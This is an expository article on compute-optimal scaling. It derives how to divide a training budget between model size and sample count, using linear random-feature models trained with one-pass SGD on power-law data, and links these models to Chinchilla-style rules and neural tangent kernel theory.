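# Splitting a compute budget between model size and training samples: the theory from linear and kernel models with power-law data

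## The budget problem: a larger model or more data

Compute-optimal training is the problem of dividing a fixed amount of computation between the size of a machine-learning model and the amount of data that trains it. A larger model can capture more detail, but it needs more computation to process each training example, so the same budget covers fewer examples. The problem matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because training them is so expensive. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers often know in advance how many processors they will have and for how long, and can usually train such a model only once. They therefore need a rule for the split before they start.

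### What one pass of training costs

A model here is a formula with M adjustable numbers, called parameters. The simplest kind, a linear model, takes a list of M numbers called features, multiplies each feature by its own parameter, and adds up the results to get a prediction. A language model is a far more complicated formula, with billions of parameters, that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it.

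N is the number of training samples, which are examples paired with the right answer. For a language model, each token of text is one sample. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For linear models, it is usually the average squared difference between prediction and target. People care about the test loss, which is the loss on samples not used in training, because a model can do well on its training samples by memorising them.

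Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to set the parameters. It starts them all at zero, draws a sample, and computes the prediction and its error. From the error it computes the gradient, a list of M numbers that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss on this sample would rise as that parameter increases. It then moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, with the step size set by the learning rate, and repeats with the next sample. The method is called "stochastic" because one sample, or a small batch, gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all possible data.

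One-pass SGD uses each sample only once. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* that language models typically train on their data once or a few times, so one-pass SGD is a decent approximation of how they are trained. Because each sample is new to the model when it arrives, the loss measured during training is also an estimate of the test loss. Hoffmann and colleagues rely on this.

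The cost is easy to count for the linear model. Given the features, a prediction takes M multiplications and the update changes M parameters, so one sample costs a fixed multiple of M operations, and N samples cost a fixed multiple of MN. Batches make no difference to the total. If each step averages the gradient over B samples, there are B times fewer steps, each B times as expensive. Leaving out the fixed multiple, the compute budget is

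C = M × N.

For language models, the same count is known as "6ND", where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With M for parameters and N for tokens, it becomes 6MN. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Computing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* leaves out a cost that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, because that cost is small when the model is wide enough. The European Commission (2025) lets companies choose how to estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act, and gives this formula as an approximation they may use for some large language models. Its example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training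 tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30%.

### A toy example

With the cost fixed at MN, the trade-off is easy to see in a small experiment. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, trained linear models of different sizes with one-pass SGD on artificial data, and plotted the loss of each against the operations spent. They dropped the factor 6. Take a budget of 10^7 operations:

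- A model with 1,600 parameters can train on 6,250 samples. That is a long run, but the model is too small to represent the target well, and its loss stays high.
- A model with 51,200 parameters could represent the target much better, but the budget runs out after about 195 samples. It is barely trained, and its loss is high too.
- The best size is around 6,400 parameters, which leaves about 1,560 samples.

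Repeating this for every budget gives a curve of lowest points, the compute-optimal frontier. It shows the lowest loss achievable with each budget and the model size that achieves it. Developers want to know how that size changes as the budget grows, for example whether to use ten times the compute on a model ten times larger, ten times more data, or some mixture.

### Power laws and the additive formula

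Answering this requires a formula for the loss, which is usually built from power laws. A quantity follows a power law in M if it is proportional to M^(-p) for some fixed exponent p. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope -p. Multiplying M by ten multiplies the quantity by 10^(-p) for any starting value of M, and halving the quantity requires 2^(1/p) times as much M. A smaller exponent therefore requires a larger increase in M, with halving taking twice as much when p = 1 and eight times as much when p = 1/3.

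Loss usually has a floor above zero, however large the model and however long the training, because the targets contain real randomness. For example, nobody can predict the next word of a text every time. The power law applies only to the excess loss, which is the loss above that floor, and only over a limited range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the typical curve as a plateau at small amounts of data, where the model does little better than a best guess, then a power-law decline, then the floor.

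The standard formula adds up two power laws:

excess loss = c1 M^(-p) + c2 N^(-q),

with c1, c2, p and q all positive. The model-size term, c1 M^(-p), is what would remain after unlimited training, because a model of size M can only represent so much. The training-time term, c2 N^(-q), is what would remain with an unlimited model, because N samples can only teach so much. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this form to their language models, and according to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) it is still a widely used way to obtain a scaling law. Simply adding the terms is an assumption, though. Paquette and colleagues show that even for linear models it is sometimes incomplete.

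### The best split

Now minimise the excess loss while keeping MN = C. The budget ties the two numbers together, so replace N by C/M:

excess loss = c1 M^(-p) + c2 C^(-q) M^q.

As M grows, the model-size term falls and the training-time term rises. Viewed as a function of log M, the sum is a falling exponential plus a rising one, which is a convex curve with a single lowest point. At that point the derivative with respect to log M is zero:

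-p c1 M^(-p) + q c2 C^(-q) M^q = 0.

Since C^(-q) M^q is just N^(-q), this is the same as

p c1 M^(-p) = q c2 N^(-q).

There is a plain reading of this condition. Making the model 1% larger lowers the model-size term by about p percent of itself. It also uses up about 1% of the samples, which raises the training-time term by about q percent of itself. At the best split, the gain and the cost cancel. Solving for M, and then using N = C/M, gives

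M = (p c1 / (q c2))^(1/(p+q)) × C^(q/(p+q)),

N = (q c2 / (p c1))^(1/(p+q)) × C^(p/(p+q)).

The exponents q/(p+q) and p/(p+q) add up to one, as they must if the product of M and N is to equal C. Putting these values back into the formula makes both terms shrink at the same rate, so

excess loss is proportional to C^(-pq/(p+q)).

Halving the excess loss gives a quick check of this exponent. Both terms must halve, which takes 2^(1/p) times the parameters and 2^(1/q) times the samples. Compute is proportional to the product of parameters and samples, so it grows by a factor of 2^(1/p + 1/q). A power law in which halving the loss multiplies compute by that factor has exponent 1/(1/p + 1/q) = pq/(p+q). This is smaller than both p and q because the extra compute has to increase both parameters and samples.

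As an illustration, suppose p = 1, q = 1/2, c1 = c2 = 1 and the budget is one million. The best model then has about 159 parameters. The table compares it with models about a tenth and ten times its size.

| Parameters M | Samples N | Model-size term | Training-time term | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62,500 | 0.0625 | 0.0040 | 0.0665 |
| 159 | 6,289 | 0.0063 | 0.0126 | 0.0189 |
| 1,600 | 625 | 0.0006 | 0.0400 | 0.0406 |

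At the best split, the training-time term is p/q = 2 times as large as the other term. With these exponents the best excess loss falls as C^(-1/3), so a well-chosen model could match the oversized one with about a tenth of the compute budget, and the undersized one with little more than 2% of it.

A different training method can change the best split even if the loss formula stays the same, because it can change how much compute a given M and N require. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) counts compute as M × N × min(M, N), the amount needed to solve a linear least-squares problem directly instead of by SGD. When there are fewer parameters than samples, this is M²N, and the same balancing argument gives M growing as C^(q/(p+2q)).

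### What the exponents fix and what the constants fix

The ratio of samples to parameters at the best split is

N/M = (q c2 / (p c1))^(2/(p+q)) × C^((p-q)/(p+q)).

The budget appears only in the last factor, and its power depends only on p and q, so these exponents determine how the split changes as the budget grows. In the example above, a budget 1,000 times larger calls for 10 times the parameters and 100 times the samples, which raises N/M from about 40 to about 400. More of the extra compute goes to the resource with the smaller exponent, because its term shrinks more slowly. If p and q are equal, M and N both grow as the square root of C and N/M stays constant. *Skaling* (2026) notes this case for language models.

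The constants c1 and c2 affect the best model size and number of samples at a given budget, but not how fast they grow with the budget. Suppose c2 in the example is eight times larger, so that the data is harder to learn from. The best model at a budget of one million shrinks fourfold, to about 40 parameters, and N/M rises from about 40 to about 635. A budget 1,000 times larger still calls for 10 times the parameters and 100 times the samples.

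The constants also depend on the units used to count the text. If the units are half as long, N doubles and c2 grows by a factor of 2^q, but q does not change. Kaplan and colleagues, whose fits have constants of the same kind, warn that the values depend on how the text was tokenized and have no "fundamental meaning". The mathematical results for linear models mostly determine the loss only up to constant factors. This is enough to derive the exponents of the split, but not the number of samples a developer should use per parameter.

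A popular rule for language models is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 1,875 per parameter. The budget problem as posed here leaves out the cost of running the model after training.

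The 20-to-1 figure comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study, named after the model they trained to test their conclusion. From over 400 training runs, they found that M and N should grow in about equal proportion, so a model twice as large needs about twice as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later revised the fitted values.

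All of these are fits to training runs, which don't show why the exponents p and q have the values they do, or whether they will hold at budgets nobody has tried. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, still lists as open the question of which properties of the data, task or architecture produce power-law scaling. For linear models trained by one-pass SGD, the exponents in a rule like Chinchilla's can be derived from two numbers that describe the data, instead of measured.

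## The linear model and its two exponents

The spectral exponent a describes how unevenly the inputs vary, and the signal exponent b describes how much each part of that variation matters for the right answer. Both are properties of an artificial problem in which a random number generator produces the inputs, a fixed linear formula turns them into targets, and a linear model with M parameters must learn the formula from samples.

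### Inputs and targets

An input x is an endless list of numbers x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on. (Computer experiments have to cut the list off somewhere, and Lin and colleagues kept up to 20,000 numbers.) Each one is an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero, and the variance of x_i is

λ_i = i^(-a).

In real data the input numbers are correlated. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. Each entry of the covariance matrix measures how strongly two input numbers vary together. Rotating the coordinate axes in the right way removes all the correlations, and the variances along the new axes are the eigenvalues of the matrix. The full list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. The artificial problem starts from the rotated axes, so "direction i" means x_i, and the directions are ordered from largest variance to smallest.

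The target is

y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3 + ...

plus, in some versions, random noise. Direction i adds λ_i w_i² to the variance of y, and b sets the size of that contribution:

λ_i w_i² = i^(-b).

Since λ_i is i^(-a), the squared weight w_i² must be i^(a-b). As i increases, the weights shrink if b is larger than a, stay the same size if b = a, and grow if b is smaller than a. In every case b must be above 1, or the target would have infinite variance.

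The table lists i^(-1.2), i^(-2) and i^(-3) for i from 1 to 10. These values are eigenvalues when the exponent is a and contributions to the target when it is b.

| Direction i | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.268 | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.189 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
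| 7 | 0.097 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.082 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.072 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The variance in the inputs is spread over many more directions when a is smaller. With a = 2, the first six directions hold 90% of it. With a = 1.2, the first ten hold only 44%, and reaching 90% takes about 57,000.

The target is a fast signal when b = 3, with the first direction accounting for 83% of its variance and the first ten for 99.6%. When b = 1.2, the signal is slow, and a model that has perfectly learned the first thousand directions still misses 22% of the variance. In general, the variance beyond direction k shrinks like k^(-(b-1)), so learning ten times as many directions cuts the missing variance a hundredfold when b = 3, but only by about a third when b = 1.2.

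The two exponents can vary independently. For example, when a = 2 and b = 1.2, the variance of the inputs along direction 1,000 is one millionth, but the squared weight there is about 250. The target depends heavily on a direction in which the inputs barely vary, which makes that dependence hard to learn.

### M random features

The model does not work with x directly. It works with M features, and each feature is a random mixture of all the input numbers:

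z_j = S_j1 x_1 + S_j2 x_2 + S_j3 x_3 + ...

The mixing numbers S_ji are drawn before training from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/M, and then stay fixed. The prediction is v_1 z_1 + ... + v_M z_M, and SGD adjusts only the M parameters v_j, starting from zero, to reduce the squared error. The matrix S is the random projection, which some authors call a sketch.

M is therefore the number of trained parameters, and it also limits what the model can represent. The projected model gives input x_i a weight of v_1 S_1i + ... + v_M S_Mi. Because only M adjustable numbers determine infinitely many weights, the model can't represent most combinations of weights, but a larger M lets it represent more of them. Lin and colleagues describe changing M as "a linear analog of varying the neural network model size".

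The projection also keeps the power law. Lin and colleagues prove that the j-th eigenvalue of the M features is within a constant factor of j^(-a) for every j up to M, with a probability that approaches one very quickly as M grows. A larger model's spectrum therefore follows the same power law over more eigenvalues.

Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, study a simpler version in which the model uses the M strongest directions, unmixed. This makes the mathematics easier, but a neural network has no ranked list of directions to pick from. The random projection mixes strong and weak directions, and for some values of a and b this mixing adds a term to the loss that the simpler version lacks.

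### Why this describes a wide neural network

A neural network is not linear in its inputs or its parameters, but a linear model can approximate a very wide one. Such networks can learn while hardly changing their parameters, and almost any function is approximately linear in its parameters when they change only slightly.

Suppose a network has output f(x) and M parameters, and training moves parameter j by a small amount δ_j. The new output is approximately

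f(x) + δ_1 φ_1(x) + ... + δ_M φ_M(x),

where φ_j(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to parameter j at the start of training. This is a linear model. The derivatives are its features and the movements δ_j are its parameters. For example, the tiny network u × tanh(wx) has two parameters, u and w, and so it has two features: tanh(wx), and ux(1 - tanh²(wx)). They are complicated functions of x, but the δ's only multiply them, so learning the δ's with squared error is ordinary linear regression.

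The neural tangent kernel (NTK) summarises these features in one function of two inputs:

K(x, x') = φ_1(x) φ_1(x') + ... + φ_M(x) φ_M(x').

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how far an SGD step on sample x' moves the prediction for x. Like a covariance matrix, the NTK of an infinitely wide network has directions and eigenvalues. These are the directions and eigenvalues of the network's features, and they give the x_i and λ_i of the linear model.

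Width matters because each output of a wide network depends on many parameters. If a million parameters all move slightly in a helpful direction, the output can change a lot while each derivative φ_j stays nearly the same. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024), a review of this field, explains that networks that use the NTK parameter scaling become kernel methods as their width goes to infinity. Rescaling the output can make a finite-width network behave the same way. This is called the fixed-feature regime, lazy training or the linearized network. Other ways of scaling the parameters, now common in practice, keep the features changing however wide the network is.

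The random projection represents a network's finite width. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that the infinitely wide network's directions can express any reasonable function, including the features of a smaller network. Each feature of the smaller network is therefore a mixture of the x_i, and the matrix S describes the mixing. The true mixing matrix of a real network is generally unknown. Bordelon and colleagues use a random one because the mathematics is manageable and the projected model approaches the infinite one as M grows. That choice is reasonable, but it is one of the weaker parts of the analogy between the model and real networks.

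M can stand for the parameter count that developers use in their compute budgets. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, use the NTK to count features. When training changes every parameter, the network has one feature for each parameter, which is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that parameter. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units therefore has many more features than the 1,000 outputs of that layer.

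The NTK also gives a possible reason for power laws. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses a classical result that if the inputs fill a d-dimensional space and the kernel can be differentiated t times, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as i^(-(1+t/d)). The eigenvalues of many kernels fall no faster than this, which gives a = 1 + t/d. On this account, high-dimensional data has an exponent only slightly above 1. With t = 2, for example, a would be 2 for two-dimensional data and 1.2 for ten-dimensional data.

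### The conditions a > 1 and b > a + 1

If a is above 1, the eigenvalues have a finite sum, which is the average squared length of the input list. This matters because an SGD step with learning rate γ on one sample multiplies the model's error on that sample by 1 - γL, where L is the squared length of the sample's feature list. If γL is above 2, the step makes the error larger. The projection leaves the squared length unchanged on average, so the average of L is also the eigenvalue sum. With a = 1.2, this average never exceeds 5.6, however many directions there are, so one fixed learning rate can work for all model sizes. With a = 0.8, it is about 27 for 10,000 directions and 75 for a million, and it keeps growing. Paquette and colleagues study a below 1, but they have to use a finite number of directions and shrink the learning rate as that number grows. Most of the other theory assumes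 a > 1.

The target's squared kernel norm is the sum of its squared weights, w_1² + w_2² + ..., and it measures how far from zero the weights must go to reproduce the target exactly. The i-th term is i^(a-b), so the norm is finite if b is greater than a + 1 and infinite otherwise. With a = 1.2 and b = 3, the sum is about 1.9. With b = 2, the terms are i^(-0.8) and the sum grows without limit.

A target with an infinite kernel norm can still be learned. In that last example the target's variance is finite and later directions contribute less and less to it, so the loss can get arbitrarily close to its floor. But no weights of finite total size reproduce the target, so a learner that starts from zero never reaches it exactly. A target with a finite kernel norm is said to lie in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Classical theory often assumes this, but Bordelon, Atanasov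 and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, consider the infinite case more typical of real datasets.

### The capacity and source conditions

Statisticians used both exponents long before anyone applied them to large neural networks. In *Optimal Rates for the Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, Caponnetto and De Vito (2007) studied a method that fits a kernel model to all samples at once while penalising a large kernel norm. They asked how fast its worst-case error falls as the number of samples grows, over a class of targets defined by two conditions.

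Later authors call Caponnetto and De Vito's condition on the spectrum the capacity condition. It requires the i-th eigenvalue to lie between two fixed multiples of i^(-a). Capacity here can be understood as the number of directions whose eigenvalue is above some threshold, since those are the ones a learner can use. If the eigenvalues are exactly i^(-a), a threshold of 0.0001 gives 100 such directions for a = 2 and about 2,150 for a = 1.2, so a smaller a means more usable directions. Caponnetto and De Vito use a smoothed version of this count, the effective dimension, which grows no faster than the threshold to the power -1/a as the threshold shrinks.

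The source condition restricts the target by requiring the sum of w_i² / λ_i^(c-1) over directions i to be finite, for a given exponent c. At c = 1 this means the target has a finite kernel norm, and a larger c requires the signal to decay faster. With power laws, the terms of the sum are i^(ac-b), so the sum is finite when c is below (b-1)/a. The ratio (b-1)/a therefore corresponds to c. Caponnetto and De Vito allow c from 1 to 2, which covers only targets with a finite kernel norm. Later work extends the range below 1.

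In Caponnetto and De Vito's setting, the source condition only limits how slowly the signal may fade, and the guarantees hold for the worst target that meets it. Setting λ_i w_i² to exactly i^(-b) describes a much more specific target, and the error on it can fall faster than the guarantee, as Paquette and colleagues find for one-pass SGD. A rate that is "optimal" in the older literature can therefore be slower than one for the power-law model without contradiction. Caponnetto and De Vito's problem also has no M, since their kernel method has access to every direction.

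### Converting between papers

Almost every paper uses different letters for the same quantities, and some use the same letters for different ones. The table translates them.

| Work | a equals | b equals | Symbol for model size | Symbol for samples or steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | a | b | M | N |
| Paquette and colleagues | 2α | 2α + 2β | d | r |
| *A Dynamical Model* | b | a | N | t |
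| Bordelon and Mori | b | a | N | T |
| *How Feature Learning Can Improve* | α | 1 + αβ | N | t |
| Caponnetto and De Vito | b | 1 + bc | none | ℓ |
| Bahri and colleagues | 1 + α_K | 1 + α_K | P | D |
| Maloney and colleagues | 1 + α | 1 + α | N | T |

Paquette and colleagues' notation has factors of two because their α describes the standard deviation of each input number and their β describes the weight w_i. Both are squared, the first to get the variance. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, β describes the part of the target beyond direction k, which shrinks like k^(-αβ). That part also shrinks like k^(-(b-1)), so b = 1 + αβ.

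Paquette and colleagues test a case with α = 0.7 and β = 1.2. This gives a = 1.4 and b = 3.8, so the kernel norm is finite. In the notation of *How Feature Learning Can Improve*, the same case has α = 1.4 and β = 2.

Bahri and colleagues and Maloney and colleagues use only one exponent because they give every direction an equally large weight on average, so b = a. A conversion table in Paquette and colleagues' appendix lists a target decay of 0 for both papers, but this is the decay of the weights alone. The entries for other papers in the same row also include the eigenvalues, so the 0 can't be compared with them.

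The words "easy" and "hard" are even more confusing, because papers define them differently. Lin and colleagues call a task relatively hard if b is at most a, and relatively easy if b is between a and a + 1. Bordelon and Mori also put the boundary at b = a, and warn about the difference in a footnote. But *How Feature Learning Can Improve* calls every task with b below a + 1 hard, those between a + 1 and 2a easy, and those above 2a "super easy". A target with a = 2 and b = 2.5 is therefore easy in the first two papers and hard in the third. Inequalities such as b < a + 1 avoid this ambiguity.

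### Where the model came from

Bahri and colleagues had already studied most of this model in 2021: a linear target built from a large pool of features, a model restricted to a projection of that pool, and a power-law spectrum. They trained the model to its optimum and derived the loss in two extreme cases, unlimited data and unlimited model size. This gave a power law for each resource, but no formula for the loss when both are limited.

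Maloney and colleagues allowed both model size and the number of training samples to be limited. They found that the covariance eigenvalues of small colour photographs, and of Wikipedia text converted to vectors, follow a rough power law from about the tenth eigenvalue onwards. Each photograph has only 3,072 input numbers, so the power law cannot continue past the 3,072nd eigenvalue. Passing the photographs through a random nonlinear layer extended the power law to more features, which a purely linear layer could not do.

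Because nonlinear layers are hard to analyse, Maloney and colleagues assumed that the data comes from a hidden space with far more directions than the model has features, and used a linear random projection from that space to the features. This is why their model reduces the number of dimensions, while real networks often turn a short input into a longer list of features. The power law in the loss ends once there are more features or samples than hidden directions. A theory with infinitely many directions has no such limit, so it cannot predict where scaling would stop.

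Their version also leaves out compute. They solve for the best parameters exactly, as if training had gone on forever. Their conclusion that M and N should grow in equal proportion resembles the Chinchilla rule, but it concerns scarce data rather than a compute budget of M times N. *A Dynamical Model* added training time in 2024. The same year, Lin et al. and Paquette et al. introduced the budget of M times N by analysing one-pass SGD.

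### What the assumptions leave out

Gaussian data makes the calculations possible because the covariance then determines everything about the inputs. Covariance doesn't fully describe real features. For example, if an input is an angle θ, the features cos θ and cos 2θ have zero correlation over the full circle, but the first completely determines the second. Atanasov and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by appealing to Gaussian universality, the principle that many models behave as if their features were Gaussian when the number of dimensions and the number of samples are both large and grow together. Lin and colleagues' general upper bounds on the loss only require that extreme inputs are not too common, though their matching lower bounds need Gaussian inputs. All of these results assume independent samples, but neighbouring tokens in a text are far from independent.

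With squared error, the gradient is proportional to the prediction error, so the equations for the average loss stay linear. Language models instead train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the token that came next. Its gradient depends nonlinearly on the predicted probabilities, so a derivation for squared error does not automatically carry over.

Random features are the most serious simplification. A real network can adapt its features to the task during training, which changes its NTK and can make important directions easier to learn. Maloney and colleagues suggested that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, since their model produces power laws without it. This is good evidence that power laws don't require feature learning, but it does not show that the exponents, which affect the best split, would be the same with it. In experiments, *A Dynamical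 Model* found better power laws in networks that learn features.

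## The basic split: directions the model cannot represent and directions it has not yet learned

A linear model trained by one-pass SGD misses part of its target for two reasons. Its M features cannot represent every direction of the data, and N samples are too few to learn the directions in which the inputs barely vary. In both cases, the model captures the directions with the most variance, up to some cut-off, and misses the rest. The excess loss is roughly the sum of the losses from the missed directions, and the best split makes the cut-offs set by M and N about equal.

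### How long SGD takes to learn a direction

Suppose for now that the model has unlimited size, sees every input number x_i directly, and trains on targets without noise. SGD starts from zero, so at first the error in weight i is the whole weight w_i. One step on a fresh sample multiplies that error, on average, by 1 - γλ_i, where γ is the learning rate. After N samples, the share of the weight that is still missing is about

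exp(-γ N λ_i) = exp(-γ N i^(-a)).

This share falls to 37% when N = i^a / γ and drops towards zero soon afterwards. The table gives this N for a learning rate of 0.1.

| Direction i | Samples needed, a = 1.5 | Samples needed, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 316,000 | 10,000,000 |

A higher learning rate would shorten the time needed to learn each direction by the same factor, but the squared length of the feature vector limits how high the rate can go. The strongest directions contribute most of that squared length, so they set the limit, and the weak directions still take a long time to learn.

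The boundary between learned and unlearned directions is fairly sharp. With a = 1.5 and 10,000 samples, SGD has learned 94% of the weight in direction 50, 63% in direction 100, 30% in direction 200 and 3% in direction 1,000. So N samples teach about the first N^(1/a) directions, leaving out the constant γ. Since the target's variance beyond direction k shrinks as k^(-(b-1)), putting k = N^(1/a) gives the training-time term:

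N^(-(b-1)/a).

Bordelon and colleagues get the same exponent in *A Dynamical Model* without assuming a sharp cut between learned and unlearned directions. They sum i^(-b) exp(-2γN i^(-a)) over all directions, where the 2 appears because the loss squares the error. Measuring i in units of N^(1/a) turns this sum into N^(-(b-1)/a) times an integral that does not depend on N.

### How many directions M features can capture

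Suppose the model has M features and unlimited training samples. The best choice of M features, averaged over random targets, would capture the M strongest directions exactly and miss the rest, leaving a loss of about M^(-(b-1)).

Random features do somewhat worse, because each feature is a mixture of strong and weak directions. Bordelon and colleagues calculate that after unlimited training the average share of weight i that is still missing is

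1 / (1 + r λ_i),

where r is the number that makes the captured shares of all directions add up to M. For a power-law spectrum, r grows as M^a, so the missing share depends only on the ratio of i to M. The table shows the result for 1,000 features and a = 1.5.

| Direction i | Share of the weight captured |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 414 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% |

The model captures 1,000 directions' worth of weight, but it spreads this over far more than 1,000 directions. This spreading raises the excess loss by a constant factor and leaves the exponent unchanged. According to a formula from Atanasov and colleagues, the excess loss of a fully trained model with unlimited data is the sum over directions i of i^(-b) times the share of direction i that the model misses. For a = b = 1.5 this comes to about 3.8 M^(-0.5), while an ideal model that keeps the first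 M directions would have about 2 M^(-0.5).

The exponent stays at b - 1 only if b is below a + 1. A strong direction i, with i well below M, has a missing share of about (i/M)^a, so it adds about i^(a-b) M^(-a) to the loss. If b is below a + 1, the directions near M contribute the largest part of the total, which scales as M^(-(b-1)). If b is above a + 1, the first few directions contribute most of the loss, which falls only as M^(-a). Bordelon and colleagues put this change at b = 2a + 1 because their estimate squares the missing share, which leaves out the part of the loss that varies from one random projection to another. The two calculations agree for every b below a + 1.

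### The split

Adding the two leftovers gives the excess loss, up to constant factors:

M^(-(b-1)) + N^(-(b-1)/a).

If M is much larger than N^(1/a), the extra parameters represent directions that training will never reach. If M is much smaller, the last samples are spent on directions that the model cannot represent. The best split therefore has M close to N^(1/a), or

N ~ M^a.

The budget C = MN is then M^(a+1), which gives

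M ~ C^(1/(a+1)), N ~ C^(a/(a+1)), excess loss ~ C^(-(b-1)/(a+1)).

The general formula for two power laws gives the same answer, with p = b - 1 and q = (b-1)/a. Since a is greater than 1, most of any extra compute goes to samples.

When a = b = 1.5, the excess loss is M^(-1/2) + N^(-1/3), and the exponents of the split are 0.4 for parameters and 0.6 for samples. If the budget grows 100-fold, the number of parameters increases by a factor of 6.3 and the number of samples by a factor of 15.8, and the excess loss falls by a factor of 2.5. The table shows this for a budget that grows from 100,000 to 10 million, with both constants set to 1.

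| Use of the budget | Parameters M | Samples N | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split of 100,000 | 163 | 615 | 0.196 |
| All the extra compute into parameters | 16,270 | 615 | 0.125 |
| All the extra compute into samples | 163 | 61,480 | 0.104 |
| Best split of 10 million | 1,026 | 9,743 | 0.078 |

Growing M and N by a factor of ten each would give 0.079, only about 2% worse than the best split. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a 0.4/0.6 split from an even one by loss alone in an experiment covering a factor of 100 in compute. But if a developer kept growing M and N in equal proportion until the budget was ten billion times the original, the excess loss would be about 40% higher than with the best split.

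### Why b drops out

The exponents of the split don't depend on b, which describes how the target is spread over the directions. The value of b only determines the error from missing everything beyond direction k, and this error is the same whether the model lacked parameters or samples. The split depends on how much M and N must grow to move the cut-off. Doubling the number of directions takes twice the parameters and 2^a times the samples, for any b.

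The value of b affects how much a larger budget reduces the excess loss. With a = 1.5, making the budget 100 times larger multiplies the optimal number of parameters by 6.3 for any b, but it cuts the excess loss by a factor of 1.4 if b = 1.2, 2.5 if b = 1.5, and 13 if b = 2.4. The value of b also affects the constant in front of C^(1/(a+1)).

Once training has gone on long enough for M to be the only limit, the loss scales as M^(-(b-1)), so its exponent doesn't depend on the spectral exponent a. But a determines how long that takes, and therefore how to split compute between M and N. With a = 1.1, M grows as compute to the power 0.48 and N as compute to the power 0.52, which is nearly even. With a = 2, the powers are 0.33 and 0.67. As a approaches 1, M and N grow in proportion.

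All of this assumes that the same cut-off argument applies to both M and N. That assumption fails when something other than missing directions dominates the loss, which can be label noise, noisy gradients, or, when b is above a + 1, the mixing in the random projection.

### Models trained to convergence

The difference between M and N comes from training time. To see this, suppose the developer reuses the same N samples until the training loss stops falling, and ignores the compute this takes.

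Gradient descent that starts from zero can only reach weights that are combinations of the training inputs. N samples allow N independent combinations, just as M features allow M. Bordelon and colleagues find that the same equation applies to both cases. If model size is unlimited, the captured shares add up to N instead of M, and the excess loss is N^(-(b-1)).

When both are finite, the smaller one sets the cut-off. Atanasov and colleagues derive a condition for this that, for training without any penalty on large weights, reads

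(M - s)(N - s) = 0,

where s is the sum of the captured shares. Since s cannot exceed either number, it equals the smaller one. Swapping M and N leaves the condition unchanged, so for b below a + 1 the excess loss has the exponent b - 1 in whichever is scarcer. This is the setting in which Maloney and colleagues concluded that M and N should grow in equal proportion. The symmetry does not mean that M and N should be equal, though. The loss for M below N contains a factor 1/(1 - M/N), which blows up as M approaches N.

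The model learns far fewer directions in a single pass than when trained to convergence on the same data. With a = 1.5, it learns about 10,000 directions in one pass over a million samples, ignoring constants, and about a million when trained to convergence. But gradient descent needs about a billion steps to reach direction one million, and a step on the whole dataset takes a million times as much compute as a step on one sample. Lin and colleagues point out this advantage of SGD over full-dataset training. When the compute budget includes training steps, each extra direction takes one more parameter but a growing number of steps, so the best split becomes uneven.

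### The mean-field calculation

Bordelon and colleagues derived these results with dynamical mean field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials. Training depends on the random dataset and the random projection, so an exact description would have to follow every weight for every draw. For large systems, though, certain averages are the same for almost any draw. Some measure how strongly the errors at two different times are correlated, and others measure how much a small disturbance at one time changes the errors later. Bordelon and colleagues found a closed set of equations for these averages and solved them.

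In the solution, each direction behaves almost as it would in an unlimited model, except that its eigenvalue λ_i is multiplied by two correction factors, one for the finite dataset and one for the finite model. Both factors start at about 1. As training continues, the factor for the scarcer resource falls towards zero, and learning stalls before the model has learned the whole target. The model-size factor stays near 1 for longer in a larger model, so a larger model also learns faster per step.

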